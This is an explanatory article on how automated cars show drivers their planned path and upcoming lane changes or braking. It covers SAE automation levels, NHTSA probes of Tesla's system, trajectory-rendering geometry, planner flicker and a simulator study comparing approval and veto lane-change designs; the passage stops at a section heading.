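# Showing drivers the car's planned path and next maneuver on the instrument cluster and center screen

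## What a planned-path display shows and who needs it

A planned-path display shows, on a screen inside a car that steers and brakes itself, where the car is about to go. The planned path is the set of positions the driving software intends the car to occupy over the next few seconds. Carmakers tend to draw it as a colored line running forward from a small image of the car. Some displays show less, perhaps only an arrow before a lane change or a notice before braking. All of these displays are called maneuver previews, and they appear on the instrument cluster (the screen behind the steering wheel), on the center screen (in the middle of the dashboard), or in the driver's forward view.

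Suppose a Tesla Model S is in the left lane of a highway, its exit is ahead on the right, and the driver has turned on a feature that steers, controls speed and follows the navigation route. According to *Navigate on Autosteer*, a page of Tesla's owner's manual, the cluster shows the driving lane as a single blue line in front of the car. When the lane change is due, a message appears at the top of the turn-by-turn list on the touchscreen, and the cluster draws the upcoming path into the right lane. The electric-car news site Electrek published a similar view from a Model S, with the turn signal appearing along with the blue line.

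Before a lane change starts, the car is still in the middle of its lane and the driver feels no sideways pull, but the display already shows which way the car will move and roughly where it will end up. A driver who has just seen a motorcycle in the right-hand mirror can compare the planned path with the motorcycle's position and cancel the lane change in time.

In a Tesla, the importance of the preview depends on a setting. By default, the driver must confirm each lane change the car proposes, using the turn signal or a pull on a stalk, and a chime sounds after three seconds without a response. An owner can turn off the confirmation, and can also turn off the chime and vibration that would otherwise announce the move. The car then signals, checks for other vehicles and changes lanes without waiting for the driver. Tesla warns that these lane changes "can occur quickly and suddenly". With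 these settings, the preview only shows the driver what the car is about to do, and it is easy to miss.

### Who is driving

The purpose of a preview depends on who is responsible for driving. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the usual standard from the engineering body SAE International, sorts automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The level applies to the feature in use, so one car may operate at different levels on different roads. It also describes the role that the design gives the person, regardless of what the person actually does. Someone who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control, which maintains speed and distance to the car ahead, is still the driver and is neglecting that role.

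In supervised automation, or Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, and the driver must watch and correct it. *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), SAE International's chart for the general public, gives lane centering combined with adaptive cruise control as the example and tells the driver "You are driving". *Levels of automation*, from the US carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, adds that the driver must be ready to take control "with or without warning". At this level, a preview is useful if it lets the driver see a bad maneuver coming in time to stop it.

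In conditional automation (Level 3), the car does all the driving within certain limits, such as in a highway traffic jam. The person may look away but must take over after a takeover request. SAE International's *Automated driving*, an older summary, calls this a "request to intervene" and defines it as a notice that the person should promptly begin or resume driving. At this level, a preview helps someone who has just looked up from a tablet understand what the car is doing.

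Driverless operation covers Levels 4 and 5. In the older SAE wording reprinted in Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation*, a Level 4 car, unlike a Level 3 car, can keep driving even if the person ignores a request to intervene. Level 5 extends this to every road and condition that a human driver could manage. The person on board is a passenger, so a preview can only make the ride more comfortable, by removing the small shock of an unexpected turn or stop.

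Carsten and Martens (2018), in *How can humans understand their automated cars*, call the line between Levels 2 and 3 "highly technical and highly tenuous". They doubt that ordinary drivers can follow it, and think drivers would rather know whether the car can change lanes by itself or handle a roundabout. The line around driverless operation is also blurred, since a Level 4 car with a steering wheel may hand the driving back where the motorway ends. These distinctions still matter for interpreting the evidence, because evidence that a display pleases passengers in a driverless shuttle doesn't show that it would help a supervising driver catch a mistake.

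Recent complaints about supervised cars show why the Level 2 test is the hard one. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which Tesla classes as a Level 2 system. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers an estimated 2.9 million cars and collects reports of cars running red lights and entering opposing lanes. Some complainants alleged that the system gave no warning of its next move. NHTSA added that some incidents appeared to involve a lane change into oncoming traffic with little notice to the driver or chance to intervene. These allegations and first impressions cannot establish that a better preview would have prevented harm, because they do not record where the drivers were looking.

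### Detection, status and intent

A modern cluster shows several kinds of information, which drivers and reviewers often talk about as if they were one. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, another manual page, describes a cluster that shows most of them. A steering-wheel icon shows the automation's status, gray when it is available and blue when it is driving. The cluster shows what the car detects by drawing the road, other vehicles, pedestrians, curbs and bicyclists around the image of the car. When traffic ahead slows down, blue arrows appear in the lane as the car slows too, which begins to show intent, or what the car will do next.

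These categories overlap a little. Tesla highlights the objects that the car is currently controlling for, so a highlighted pedestrian is both something the car has detected and a hint that it may brake. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* describes a message on the cluster of a later Model S that tells the driver when the car is taking an action such as a highway lane change. A message that appears as the maneuver starts gives the driver very little preview of it. General Motors more clearly distinguishes a planned lane change from one under way in its Driving Visualizer, a display for cars with its hands-free system, Super Cruise. According to GMC, a gray guideline appears in the target lane while the car looks for an opening and turns green once the lane change begins.

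Even a good display of what the car detects does not replace a display of what it plans to do, because drivers cannot reliably predict the car's behavior from what it detects. Carsten and Martens report that systems often indicate that they detect the lane markings and still drive out of the lane. Tesla cautions that the software may use things that the visualization leaves out, so a car can brake for an object that never appeared on the screen. Carsten and Martens also point out that the dangerous item is the one the car has missed, which a supervising driver can find only by noticing that it is not on the display.

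NHTSA treats what the automation perceives, what it plans and what it shows the driver as separate facts. In its December 2025 letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE25012-01*, NHTSA asked for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first traffic violation. The timeline was to list whether the automation was on, what it perceived, what it planned to do (including the target lane), and how it indicated that plan to the driver. In the same letter, NHTSA proposed to assess these indications by whether they were accurate, conspicuous and early enough for a driver to supervise safely and intervene.

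A planned-path display shows the car's intended movements. The status icon and the drawings of other cars matter here mainly because they compete with it for the driver's attention.

### Head-down and head-up

A head-down display requires the driver to look away from the road to read it. The cluster and the center screen are both head-down, though the center screen is usually further from the line of sight. A head-up display puts its image in or near the forward view, often as a reflection in the windshield. An augmented-reality head-up display makes its marks, such as a lane-change arrow, appear to lie on the road.

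Nearly every car already has a head-down screen, and a software update can add a path to it at little cost. But drivers must look away from the road to see it, and at 30 meters per second (108 km/h), a car travels 30 meters during a one-second glance at the cluster. Carsten and Martens describe a related problem with status icons. On some cars, a steering symbol on the cluster fades from green to gray when lane-keeping stops working properly, and a driver who is watching the road as they should will notice this only by chance. The same driver could also miss a path that bends the wrong way on that screen.

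Carsten and Martens recommend that Level 2 displays show only minimal information, preferably head-up, and that more detailed displays wait for Levels 3 and 4. They judged Tesla's detailed cluster view of surrounding traffic better at building trust than at preparing drivers to intervene, and thought it would hold drivers' eyes and minds for too long. This criticism applies less clearly to a single line showing the car's path for the next few seconds, which takes less reading and tells drivers something they can't learn by looking outside. Carsten and Martens also note that people driving manually know what they are going to do, whereas with automation they learn it only once the car starts to respond, unless something informs them earlier. The question is therefore whether knowing the maneuver early gives drivers more time than the glance takes.

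Much of the research on previews has focused on head-up displays. Manca, de Winter and Happee (2015), in *Visual displays for automated driving*, surveyed 23 documents and picked out six designs. The European research project HAVEit had proposed an instrument-cluster layout with a scale of automation levels, a monitor of the speed and lane-keeping functions, and a message field. This layout covers status, detection and occasional advice. The survey's example of a drawn lane change came from an augmented-reality head-up display in a simulator.

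Results for augmented-reality displays do not automatically apply to the instrument cluster, or vice versa. An augmented-reality display draws the path over the real lane, so if the path runs into a parked truck, the driver sees the line touch the truck. With a cluster display, the driver has to remember the path, look up, and work out where it would lead on the real road.

### What supervising asks of the driver

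Situation awareness means perceiving what is around the car, understanding it, and projecting what happens next. For example, a driver with situation awareness sees a van in the mirror, realizes that it is faster, and predicts that it will be alongside in four seconds. A preview helps the driver project what happens next by showing the car's own next move, but it does not help a driver who has not seen the van.

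A silent failure is an automation error that comes with no warning, as when a car drifts toward the shoulder while its icon stays blue. In a separate case, opened in October 2024 and later upgraded to an engineering analysis, NHTSA has investigated whether Tesla's system failed in poor visibility to detect its own degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. The case covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. Silent failures are the best argument for showing the planned path to a supervising driver. If the software detects no fault, it won't ask the driver to take over, but the screen can still show the path the software plans to follow.

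A driver can correct the automation by intervening, which means steering or braking against it without a request from the car. For instance, the driver might pull the wheel back when the car begins to enter a bus lane. An intervention is false if the automation was behaving correctly, as when a driver brakes hard for a queue that the car was about to brake for anyway. Showing the driver the planned stop might prevent that kind of false intervention.

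Time to collision, a measure of how much room the driver had, is the number of seconds left before impact if speed and course stay the same. It equals the gap divided by the closing speed. A car traveling at 30 meters per second toward a stationary truck 90 meters ahead has a time to collision of three seconds.

Trust calibration is how well a driver's trust in the automation matches its reliability. A well-calibrated driver watches closely at roundabouts, where the car has made mistakes before, and worries less on a straight motorway. Carsten and Martens note that a driver who barely trusts a very unreliable system is perfectly calibrated, and they regard too much trust as more dangerous than too little. Studies in which a display increased trust are therefore harder to interpret, since the increase can be an improvement if the car is reliable but a hazard if it is not.

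### Four outcomes that can come apart

Researchers have tested how previews affect four outcomes. Anticipation is whether people know what the car will do before it does it. Comfort is how pleasant and unstressful the ride feels, which researchers mostly measure by asking people. Intervention timing is how early drivers act when they need to, and detection of wrong paths is whether they notice that the planned maneuver is a mistake.

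The four need not rise together. Anticipation seems to come first, because a driver can't object to a maneuver without knowing about it. But a driver can predict a lane change perfectly and still not notice that the new lane is for oncoming traffic. The line on the screen shows the plan, but the driver has to check the road to judge whether the plan is good, and reading the line leaves less time for that.

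Comfort can even conflict with the other goals. In Carsten and Martens's model, a more reliable system increases drivers' comfort and trust but lengthens their response times, because they pay less attention. The model covers the car's reliability, not its displays, but a smooth, confident-looking path could plausibly have a similar effect by making the car seem more reliable than it is. Experiments would need to test this.

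Noticing an error does not guarantee action. Carsten and Martens cite a simulator study by Miller and colleagues (2016) that compared drivers' questionnaire answers about a situation with what they did when they encountered it. Many intervened after answering that the car could handle the situation, while others answered that it could not and then did not intervene. Asking drivers whether a path looks wrong therefore does not measure whether they would intervene.

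Early intervention can be a bad sign, because a nervous driver who grabs the wheel at every lane change shown on the display will also be early for the dangerous one. Average reaction times will make the display look better than it is unless the researchers also count interventions made when the car was driving correctly.

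## Turning a planned trajectory into a picture on a screen

Driving software plans a path as a short list of future positions, each with a time attached, rather than as a line. *Don't Shake the Wheel* (Song, Jia et al., 2025) describes an "end-to-end" planner, a kind now common in research, in which one neural network turns camera images into a driving plan. The network outputs 6 or 12 positions, half a second apart, to cover three or six seconds. Each position is a pair of numbers, the distances in meters ahead of the car and to its side. The network proposes 18 such lists at once, six for each of three commands (left, right and straight on), and scores each list, but the car follows only one.

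At a steady 60 km/h, neighboring positions are 8.3 meters apart. If the car is going to brake, each gap is shorter than the one before it. The spacing therefore shows the planned speed, and drawing a plain line through the positions hides it.

### From positions to a ribbon

Spießl (2011), in *Assessment and Support of Error Recognition in Automated Driving*, a doctoral thesis he researched at BMW, sets out the whole construction for a display he called the Magic Carpet. He started from a curve that needs only three numbers:

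y = y0 + θx + ½κx²

Here x is the distance ahead of the car and y is the sideways position at that distance, both in meters. The first term, y0, is the car's current distance from the center of its lane. The heading angle θ, in radians, is the angle between the direction the car is pointing and the direction of the curve, so every meter forward adds θ meters sideways. The curvature κ is one divided by the radius of the bend, and its contribution to y grows with the square of x.

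If a car is centered and pointing along the lane (y0 and θ are both zero) at the start of a bend with a radius of 300 meters, its path 50 meters ahead lies about 4.2 meters to the side, which is more than a lane's width. A heading angle of one degree would shift that point by another 0.9 meters.

The equation approximates a circle, and its error grows with distance. On the same bend, the error is about 3 centimeters at 50 meters and half a meter at 100 meters. The equation also curves in only one direction, so it cannot describe a lane change, in which the car steers out and then straightens up. To draw a lane change, the display has to follow the planner's own positions, usually with a smooth curve through them.

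To turn the curve into a ribbon, Spießl's program placed ten points at equal distances along it, starting one meter in front of the car. It copied each point to the left and right by half the simulated car's 1.79-meter width, joined the copies into an outline and filled it with a slightly transparent color. While the automation worked properly, the program set y0 and θ to zero and took κ from the lane, which put the ribbon in the middle of the lane.

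Spießl measured everything relative to the lane, so a sideways shift was always a shift across the lane. A designer who measures from the car has to shift the points at right angles to the path instead. If the path at the point (x, y) has turned left by an angle φ, and the car's width is w, the left-hand copy of the point belongs at (x − ½w sin φ, y + ½w cos φ). Shifting the points sideways relative to the car would draw the ribbon 13% too narrow where the path has turned 30 degrees, making the gap beside a parked car look wider than it is.

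The program also had a setting for whether the ribbon is drawn over or under other vehicles. Spießl lists a path drawn across the back of the car in front among the unsolved problems of augmented-reality head-up displays. Cluster designers face the same choice when the path reaches the image of a truck. If the truck hides the path, the driver may not be able to tell whether the car plans to stop there.

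### How far ahead the drawing reaches

Spießl set the preview horizon to three seconds, so the ribbon was as long as the distance the car covers in that time (50 meters at 60 km/h, 100 meters at 120 km/h). He limited its length to between 20 and 150 meters. These limits are sensible, but when they apply, the ribbon's tip no longer marks where the car will be in three seconds. Below 24 km/h the ribbon stays 20 meters long, so at 10 km/h its tip shows where the car will be in about seven seconds.

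A longer horizon gives the driver more time to object, but the far end of a plan is the part most likely to change. Song and colleagues compared each plan with the one made just before it, over the period that both covered. On recorded drives from the nuScenes dataset, their planner's successive plans differed by an average of 0.30 meters over a one-second horizon and 0.78 meters over three seconds. In scenes with turns, the difference over six seconds was about 1.9 meters, a little more than a car's width, which was 0.97 meters (a third) less than with an earlier planner.

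Toyota used a different kind of drawing in a simulator experiment on avoiding collisions. Its head-up display showed three markers above an icon of the front of the car, between two white lines for the lane edges. The markers showed the car's sideways position one, two and three seconds ahead, but the display did not place them on the road itself.

A ribbon shows the strip of road the car will cover, including its width, so a driver can compare that strip with a curb or a parked van. It shows timing less clearly. If the ribbon drifts left 40 meters ahead, a driver going 60 km/h has to work out that this is a little over two seconds away. Toyota's markers show the timing directly. If the two nearer markers are centered and the third is off to the left, the car will move left between two and three seconds from now. But the markers don't show the car's outline or what the car does between them.

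Neither drawing necessarily shows braking. A car traveling at 60 km/h and about to brake at 3 meters per second squared will cover 36.5 meters in the next three seconds, but a ribbon whose length depends only on current speed will still be 50 meters long. If the designer ended the ribbon at the last planned position, it would shorten as soon as the software decided to brake. Markers at their true distances would show more, because they would sit at 15, 27 and 36.5 meters instead of 17, 33 and 50, with the gaps shrinking as the car slowed. In the version Toyota tested, the markers showed the sideways position, so a driver could see a swerve coming more easily than a stop.

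### Fitting 100 meters of road onto a small screen

Suppose a cluster has 100 millimeters of height for the path and draws the road from directly above, at the same scale in both directions. At 120 km/h, a three-second path is 100 meters long, so one meter of road takes up one millimeter of screen. A car 1.79 meters wide is drawn less than 2 millimeters wide, and a sideways error of half a meter is half a millimeter on the screen.

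Half a millimeter on a screen 750 millimeters from the driver's eyes spans about 2 arcminutes (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree). People with normal eyesight can make out details of about 1 arcminute when they look steadily at a sharp, high-contrast image, but a supervising driver only glances at the screen, and the picture is often moving. An error of half a meter matters on the road because it can take a car much closer to the edge of its lane. On the simulated road that Spießl used, lanes were 3.75 meters wide and a centered car had 0.98 meters to spare on each side, so an error of that size took it about halfway to the line.

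The table shows how the picture changes with speed if the path always fills the same 100 millimeters.

| Speed | Length of a 3-second path | Car's width on screen | 0.5 m error on screen | Error as seen from 750 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 25 m | 7.2 mm | 2 mm | 9 arcminutes |
| 60 km/h | 50 m | 3.6 mm | 1 mm | 4.6 arcminutes |
| 120 km/h | 100 m | 1.8 mm | 0.5 mm | 2.3 arcminutes |

The error is hardest to see at high speed, when the driver has the least time. Also, if this rescaling makes the ribbon always fill the same space, its length no longer shows the car's speed.

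One remedy is to stretch only the sideways scale. With a fivefold stretch, the half-meter error at 120 km/h grows to 2.5 millimeters, or about 11 arcminutes, which a driver could notice in a glance. But the stretch also exaggerates curves and angles. A gentle bend with a radius of 1,000 meters looks like one of 200 meters, and a path that leaves the lane at one degree seems to leave it at five. Small, harmless corrections could then look like swerves, and some drivers might grab the wheel unnecessarily. The car would be about 9 millimeters wide and 5 millimeters long at this scale, so the designer has to draw it to a different scale from the road. The driver can then no longer judge by eye whether the car fits through a gap.

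The other common remedy is perspective, which most people find natural because they see the road that way through the windshield. The program places a virtual camera behind and above the car and divides each point's sideways distance by its distance from that camera. The chipmaker Texas Instruments describes the same step for the guide lines on reversing-camera screens. The program first calculates the paths of the tires as seen from above, then transforms them so that they converge toward a vanishing point.

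Suppose the imaginary camera is 10 meters behind the car's nose and 5 meters above the road, looking straight ahead, with the magnification set so that the nose appears 100 millimeters below the horizon. A half-meter error then measures 10 millimeters on the screen at the nose, 3.3 millimeters at 20 meters ahead and 0.9 millimeters at 100 meters. All of these are larger than the half millimeter on the true-scale map, but the gain is greatest close to the car, and at 120 km/h the car covers the first 20 meters in 0.6 seconds.

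Perspective also compresses distances ahead of the car. In this example, the first 20 meters of road take up two-thirds of the space between the car's nose and the horizon, while the stretch from 50 to 100 meters takes up less than 8 millimeters. The far end of such a drawing is therefore little help to a driver judging whether the car will stop at the line or just past it.

Spießl's head-down version of the Magic Carpet used a 10.4-inch screen in the center console. It showed live video of the road with the planned path drawn on it as a ribbon, so the path and the real lane markings appeared in the same picture. Errors still looked small at a distance, but the driver did not have to work out where the path lay on the real road, as drivers must with a cluster that draws a simplified road.

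### Shapes that people misread

Spießl tried several shapes before he settled on a plain ribbon as wide as the car, which most of his test drivers understood without explanation. His first alternative showed only where the wheels would go, as two narrow tracks. Drivers kept confusing the tracks with road markings, sometimes with the temporary lines at construction sites. He then combined a central ribbon with thin outer lines showing how far the side mirrors reach, but drivers found it cluttered and no more useful. When he colored the whole lane, they objected that the marking had no direct connection to the car or its position.

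He reports these reactions without counting them, so they are closer to design notes than to experimental results. They also concern marks meant to appear on the road in the driver's forward view. Drivers are less likely to mistake two tracks for real paint on a cluster with a stylized road, since nobody steers by the lines on a cluster. They could easily make that mistake on a center screen that shows camera video.

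A display can show either the radius of a bend or how hard the bend will push the driver sideways. That push, the lateral acceleration, equals the speed squared divided by the radius, so a display based on it would draw the same bend as sharper at a higher speed. In *HMI for anticipation of upcoming curvature in automated lateral control*, Rittger, Wiedemann and colleagues from Opel, General Motors and the traffic-research company WIVW compared the two methods on German roads.

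In both studies, a trained driver secretly drove a right-hand-drive Opel. The participant sat in the left-hand seat, wore a hat with a flap that hid the driver, and believed the car was steering itself. In the first study, 24 people rated the sharpness of 29 curves without seeing any display. Their ratings rose closely with lateral acceleration (a correlation of 0.805), which seemed to favor showing lateral acceleration on the display. But the driver took each curve at a set speed, and at a given speed a tighter curve also produces more lateral acceleration, so the study could not show which of the two people were judging.

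In the second study, another 24 people each covered the same 21.4-kilometer motorway route at two speeds. A 7-inch head-down screen showed two lines that bent to the left or right in 13 steps. In the radius version, a bend with a 749-meter radius appeared as step 9 at either speed. In the acceleration version, it appeared as step 4 at 130 km/h and step 2 at 90 km/h. Participants rated the radius version as significantly more useful, though not more satisfying, and most preferred it when they had to choose. The preference was clearest at the lower speed and in wide bends. When participants set the picture themselves with a slider, they bent the lines by about the same amount at both speeds.

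This result is helpful for drawing a planned path, because a supervising driver compares the drawing with the road, which does not change shape when the car speeds up. The ratings show which drawing passengers found suitable, but not whether people would notice a mistake in it, because these passengers never saw a wrong curve on the screen.

The radius version also had a weakness, because it used its sharpest picture for every bend with a radius under 200 meters. An exit ramp with a 28-meter radius therefore looked the same as a bend with a 138-meter radius. If the car had planned to take the ramp as though it were the gentler bend, the display would not have shown the difference.

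### When the plan changes

A car makes a new plan several times a second, and the rate affects the driving itself. *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026) tested the same trained driving model in simulation at 10 and 20 updates per second. At the faster rate, departures from the route fell from 11.3 to 4.3 per kilometer, but the overall driving score changed by no more than it varied between runs.

Car screens usually redraw faster than the planner updates the path, so between plans the program has to slide the old path toward the car as the car moves along it. A car traveling 30 meters per second covers 3 meters between plans if the planner updates 10 times per second, and 15 meters if it updates twice per second. If the program doesn't move the path, the picture lags behind the car's motion and then jumps when the next plan arrives.

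The ribbon may still jump, because the new plan can differ from the old one. Song and colleagues attribute this to planners that choose the highest-scoring path from the current camera frame alone. When two paths score almost equally, a slight change in the image or a brief obstruction of a camera's view can reverse their order. The ribbon on the screen would then flick from one side of an obstacle to the other and back.

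The planned speed can flicker too. *CodeWAM* (2026) compares plans made half a second apart in a single example. Its own planner kept its intended speeds consistent over three updates, while two others exceeded the paper's limit for inconsistency. A ribbon that ended at the last planned position would lengthen and shorten in such a case, even if it stayed in its lane. The comparison covers only planned speeds, not the car's actual motion.

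Planners can reduce this flicker by taking earlier plans into account. Song and colleagues find the greatest distance between each candidate path and the previous plan, then pick the candidate for which that distance is smallest. The network combines that choice with information from earlier plans to produce improved candidates. The planner in *ExecDiffuser* (2026) kept the same maneuver through five successive plans on a recorded drive, where a less steady planner might have alternated between open space and a tighter gap. The system in *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) keeps the shape of the chosen path but adjusts its timing, so that the planned acceleration changes gradually from the car's current value to the new one. About 63% of the change takes place in the first 0.6 seconds. If the car is cruising and the new plan calls for braking at 3 meters per second squared, the planned braking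 reaches about 1.9 meters per second squared after 0.6 seconds.

A planner that remembers its earlier plans can also keep one that no longer fits. *Not All History Helps* (2026) reports that the planner of Song and colleagues drifted further from its earlier plans over three successive updates in one scene. The paper proposes using an old plan only as far as it still suits the traffic. If the car in front starts to brake, the proposed system changes how much weight it gives the previous plan before choosing a new one.

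All of this smoothing happens in the planner, so the car drives the smoothed path and a screen that shows it is accurate. Smoothing in the display is more dangerous because it changes what the driver sees without changing what the car does. Suppose the screen gets ten plans a second and blends each picture from 80% of the last one and 20% of the new plan. This removes small tremors, but when the plan changes to a different lane, the picture has moved only about halfway there after three updates and two-thirds of the way after half a second. During that time, the end of the ribbon is drawn around the line between the lanes, which is not where the planned path ends.

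Blending the old plan with the new one causes a worse error around an obstacle. If the old plan passed a stopped truck on the left and the new plan passes it on the right, the average of the two runs into the truck. A driver who believed the picture would have good reason to brake. Blending can also make an unsafe new plan look safer than it is if the old plan was safe. This happens in the first few tenths of a second, when a warning is most useful.

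A designer can avoid most of this by smoothing only small differences and switching to the new path at once when it differs by more than, say, half a car's width. The jump would then show the driver that the car had changed its plan. But if the planner often makes changes that large, drivers might learn to ignore the jumps.

### What production systems draw

A further difficulty is that the software may contain more than one path. Openpilot, a driver-assistance system that owners add to cars from many manufacturers, is an example. According to *openpilot 0.10*, release notes published in 2025 by its maker, comma, the neural network in earlier versions predicted the path that a human would be driving in the same scene. That path could start somewhere other than the car's actual position. If the car had drifted to the right side of its lane, for example, the path might start in the middle.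 A separate routine then worked out a feasible way for the car to get there.

In such a system, a screen that draws the network's path shows a goal, and the car may take a different route to it. Openpilot's display at one stage switched to drawing the routine's output because it began at the car and better represented what the car would attempt. Version 0.10 removes the routine from steering, and comma trained the new network to produce a path that starts at the car's current position and returns smoothly to the center of the lane. In the ordinary driving mode, however, a conventional rule still controls the distance to the car ahead, so the car's actual speed may differ from the network's planned speed. In the more experimental mode, the network also controls speed, and openpilot colors the path to show the planned acceleration at each point, which a plain ribbon leaves out.

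Other cars use color differently. On General Motors' guideline, for example, it shows the stage of a lane change. On its support page for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla describes its blue line only as representing "your driving path". It doesn't give the line's length in seconds, its scale, or how closely it follows the latest plan. An owner can learn this only by watching the line and the road together.

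Tesla shows the road and surrounding vehicles on the instrument cluster in the Model X and on the center touchscreen in the Model Y, according to their manuals. A Model Y driver therefore has to look farther from the road to check the path.

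## Announcing lane changes and braking before they happen

A planned path stays on the screen and changes with every new plan, while an announcement appears only before a specific maneuver, such as a lane change or stop, and disappears afterwards. An announcement gives less detail than a path about where the car will go, but it can come earlier. For example, the software might decide to overtake a truck ten seconds before a gap opens. For most of that time, a path that shows only the next three seconds would continue straight behind the truck, but an arrow on the cluster could already point left.

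### What each kind of announcement tells the driver

An arrow is the quickest cue to read, but it shows only the direction of the move. A driver on a four-lane road can't tell from it whether the car will cross one lane or two, or whether it will go now or wait for a van to pass.

Highlighting the target lane shows where the car will end up, so the driver knows which lane to check in the mirror. General Motors' guideline works this way. An arrow or a highlighted lane can appear as soon as the software has chosen the maneuver.

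A line of text takes longer to read, but it can give the reason for a maneuver. A driver who reads that the car plans to move right for an exit, and knows that roadworks have closed it, can reject the lane change without looking in the mirror.

A countdown shows the time left before a maneuver begins. The software can't start one until it has determined when that will be, so a countdown usually appears later than an arrow could. If the gap in traffic closes with two seconds left, the countdown has to stop or restart, and a driver who has seen several restarts has little reason to trust the next countdown.

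Before the car brakes, the screen can show a short notice or mark the planned stopping point, for instance with a bar across the drawn lane. The bar is more useful because the driver can compare its position with the stop line or the last car in a queue. It can appear as soon as the software plans the stop, which may be several seconds before the car slows.

In the online survey reported in *Evaluation of graphical human-machine interfaces for turning manoeuvres in automated vehicles* (2021), participants watched videos of five displays that announced turns, and their ratings showed no clear favorite. The level of abstraction they preferred varied with their trust in automation and their affinity for technology.

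### From the decision to the new lane

An automated lane change begins when the software determines that another lane would be better. The car announces the change, waits, and then moves, either completing the change or abandoning it. The wait gives other road users time to see the turn signal, the software time to find a gap, and the driver time to check the mirror and reject the change if necessary.

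Under the original text of UN Regulation No. 171 (available on EUR-Lex), an international rule for approving supervised automation, a lane change should add no more than 1.5 meters per second squared of sideways acceleration. By a rough calculation, a car that moves over smoothly and just reaches that limit needs about four seconds to change lanes if the lanes are 3.75 meters wide, as in Spießl's simulator. The side of the car reaches the lane line after about 1.5 seconds. A driver who learns of the lane change only from the car's movement therefore has about 1.5 seconds to notice it, look in the mirror and steer back. Three seconds of advance notice would triple that time.

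A driver can command a lane change, approve it or veto it. A driver who commands it, usually with the turn signal, already knows what the car will do, so the display only has to confirm that the car registered the command. The car can also propose a lane change and wait for the driver's approval, or announce one and go ahead unless the driver cancels it.

Whether the car needs the driver's approval to change lanes or only lets the driver veto the change matters most when the driver misses the announcement. A car that needs approval stays in its lane, and the driver loses a little time, but a car that only allows a veto changes lanes anyway. A small icon on the cluster may therefore be good enough for requesting approval but not for announcing a change the driver would have to veto. A Tesla owner who turns off the lane-change confirmation switches from approval to a veto.

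Approval has its own weakness, because a driver can say yes without checking anything. An experiment in Japan measured how often that happens.

### Four designs for passing a traffic jam

Muslim, Abe and colleagues (2024) put 40 drivers aged 22 to 69 in a moving-base simulator at the University of Tsukuba for *Changing Lanes with Conditional Driving Automation*, published by the Japan Automobile Research Institute. The simulated car drove itself at Level 3, so the drivers did not have to supervise it. It traveled at 60 km/h on a straight two-lane highway until it came up behind traffic moving at 20 km/h and slowed down. Cars in the right-hand lane kept passing at 60 km/h, ten seconds apart.

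The announcements appeared on a head-down display, a 7-by-4-inch screen in the dashboard to the left of the driver. A sound played whenever the message changed, so drivers could notice the change without looking at the screen.

Each driver tried all four designs, in a balanced order. They differed in what the car could do about the jam:

- Follow only: the screen reported the slow traffic, and the car stayed behind it unless the driver took over.
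- Advice: after four seconds, the screen also recommended that the driver take over and change lanes.
- Approval: after four seconds, the car asked for permission to overtake. If the driver pressed a button within six seconds, it changed lanes by itself.
- Veto: after four seconds, the screen said that the car would overtake in six seconds. It did so unless the driver pressed the button or took over.

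| Design | Drivers who took over | Changed lanes by hand | Car changed lanes itself | Stayed behind the jam | Average time gap to a car in the next lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow only | 36 | 34 | not possible | 6 | 1.12 s |
| Advice | 37 | 37 | not possible | 3 | 0.83 s |
| Approval | 2 | 2 | 36 | 2 | 0.47 s |
| Veto | 12 | 9 | 25 | 6 | 0.55 s |

Nearly everyone wanted to get past the jam. With every design, between 34 and 38 of the 40 cars ended up in the faster lane, so the announcements mostly changed whether the driver or the car made the lane change. With the veto design, fifteen drivers pressed the button to stop the automatic lane change, and nine of them then changed lanes themselves. These nine evidently didn't object to overtaking, but they may have wanted to choose the moment or may not have trusted the car to do it.

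Some drivers did not check whether a lane change was safe, even though they knew it was coming. Every driver who changed lanes by hand first looked in the right mirror for at least two seconds. But 11 of the 36 who approved an automatic change pressed the button without checking the mirror, and six did not check it before the veto design's automatic change. Across the whole drive, though, drivers spent less time looking away from the road and mirrors with the approval and veto designs than with the other two.

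The automatic lane changes also left smaller gaps. A gap of 0.47 seconds at 60 km/h is about 8 meters, measured from the front of one car to the front of the other. Cars in the passing lane were ten seconds apart, so a better-timed change could have left several seconds on each side. Nobody crashed in the experiment, but Muslim and colleagues had not expected the smaller gaps and warn that they could be dangerous for other road users.

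The time from detecting the jam to steering out of the lane was significantly longer with the veto design than with approval or advice. The veto design had a built-in wait of four plus six seconds, so its result mostly reflects that wait. Drivers who pressed the approval button chose when to press it, and they started the lane change before that much time had passed.

### Why the ratings and the button presses disagree

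After all four drives, the participants rated each design from 0 to 10 on understanding, trust, acceptance, control and attention. They rated the follow-only and advice designs significantly higher on acceptance than the approval and veto designs. They also rated the veto design significantly lower on trust than the follow-only and advice designs. Yet they used the approval design the most, letting it drive the car for an average of 381 seconds, compared with 308 for follow-only and 278 for advice.

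Part of the confusion is that "acceptance" and "preference" mean nearly the same thing here, since the acceptance question asked how far people would prefer to use the system in the real world. A car that cannot change lanes on its own has one fewer way to frighten its driver and never requires a quick decision. People could easily choose that car for their own commute and still press the button when the simulator offered them a way out of a traffic jam.

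Trust depended more on how much time drivers had to respond. They said it was hard to trust a car that gave them only six seconds to decide whether to cancel its action while faster vehicles were passing. When the car needed their approval, they also had six seconds, but it stayed in its lane if they didn't answer.

The approval design scored slightly higher than the veto design on every question, but the detailed results show no significant difference between the two on acceptance, and the significant differences listed for trust do not include this pair. The paper's abstract nevertheless says that drivers trusted and accepted the approval design more. Drivers' actions (36 approved, while 15 vetoed) are therefore stronger evidence that they prefer approval than their answers are.

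In the experiment, the car never proposed a lane change that a driver had to veto for safety. The road was straight and dry, and traffic was light. These were Level 3 conditions, and four drivers fell asleep during the automated driving. The results show how people respond to a sensible proposal, but not whether a supervising driver would catch a bad one in six seconds.

### The cost of answering on a touchscreen

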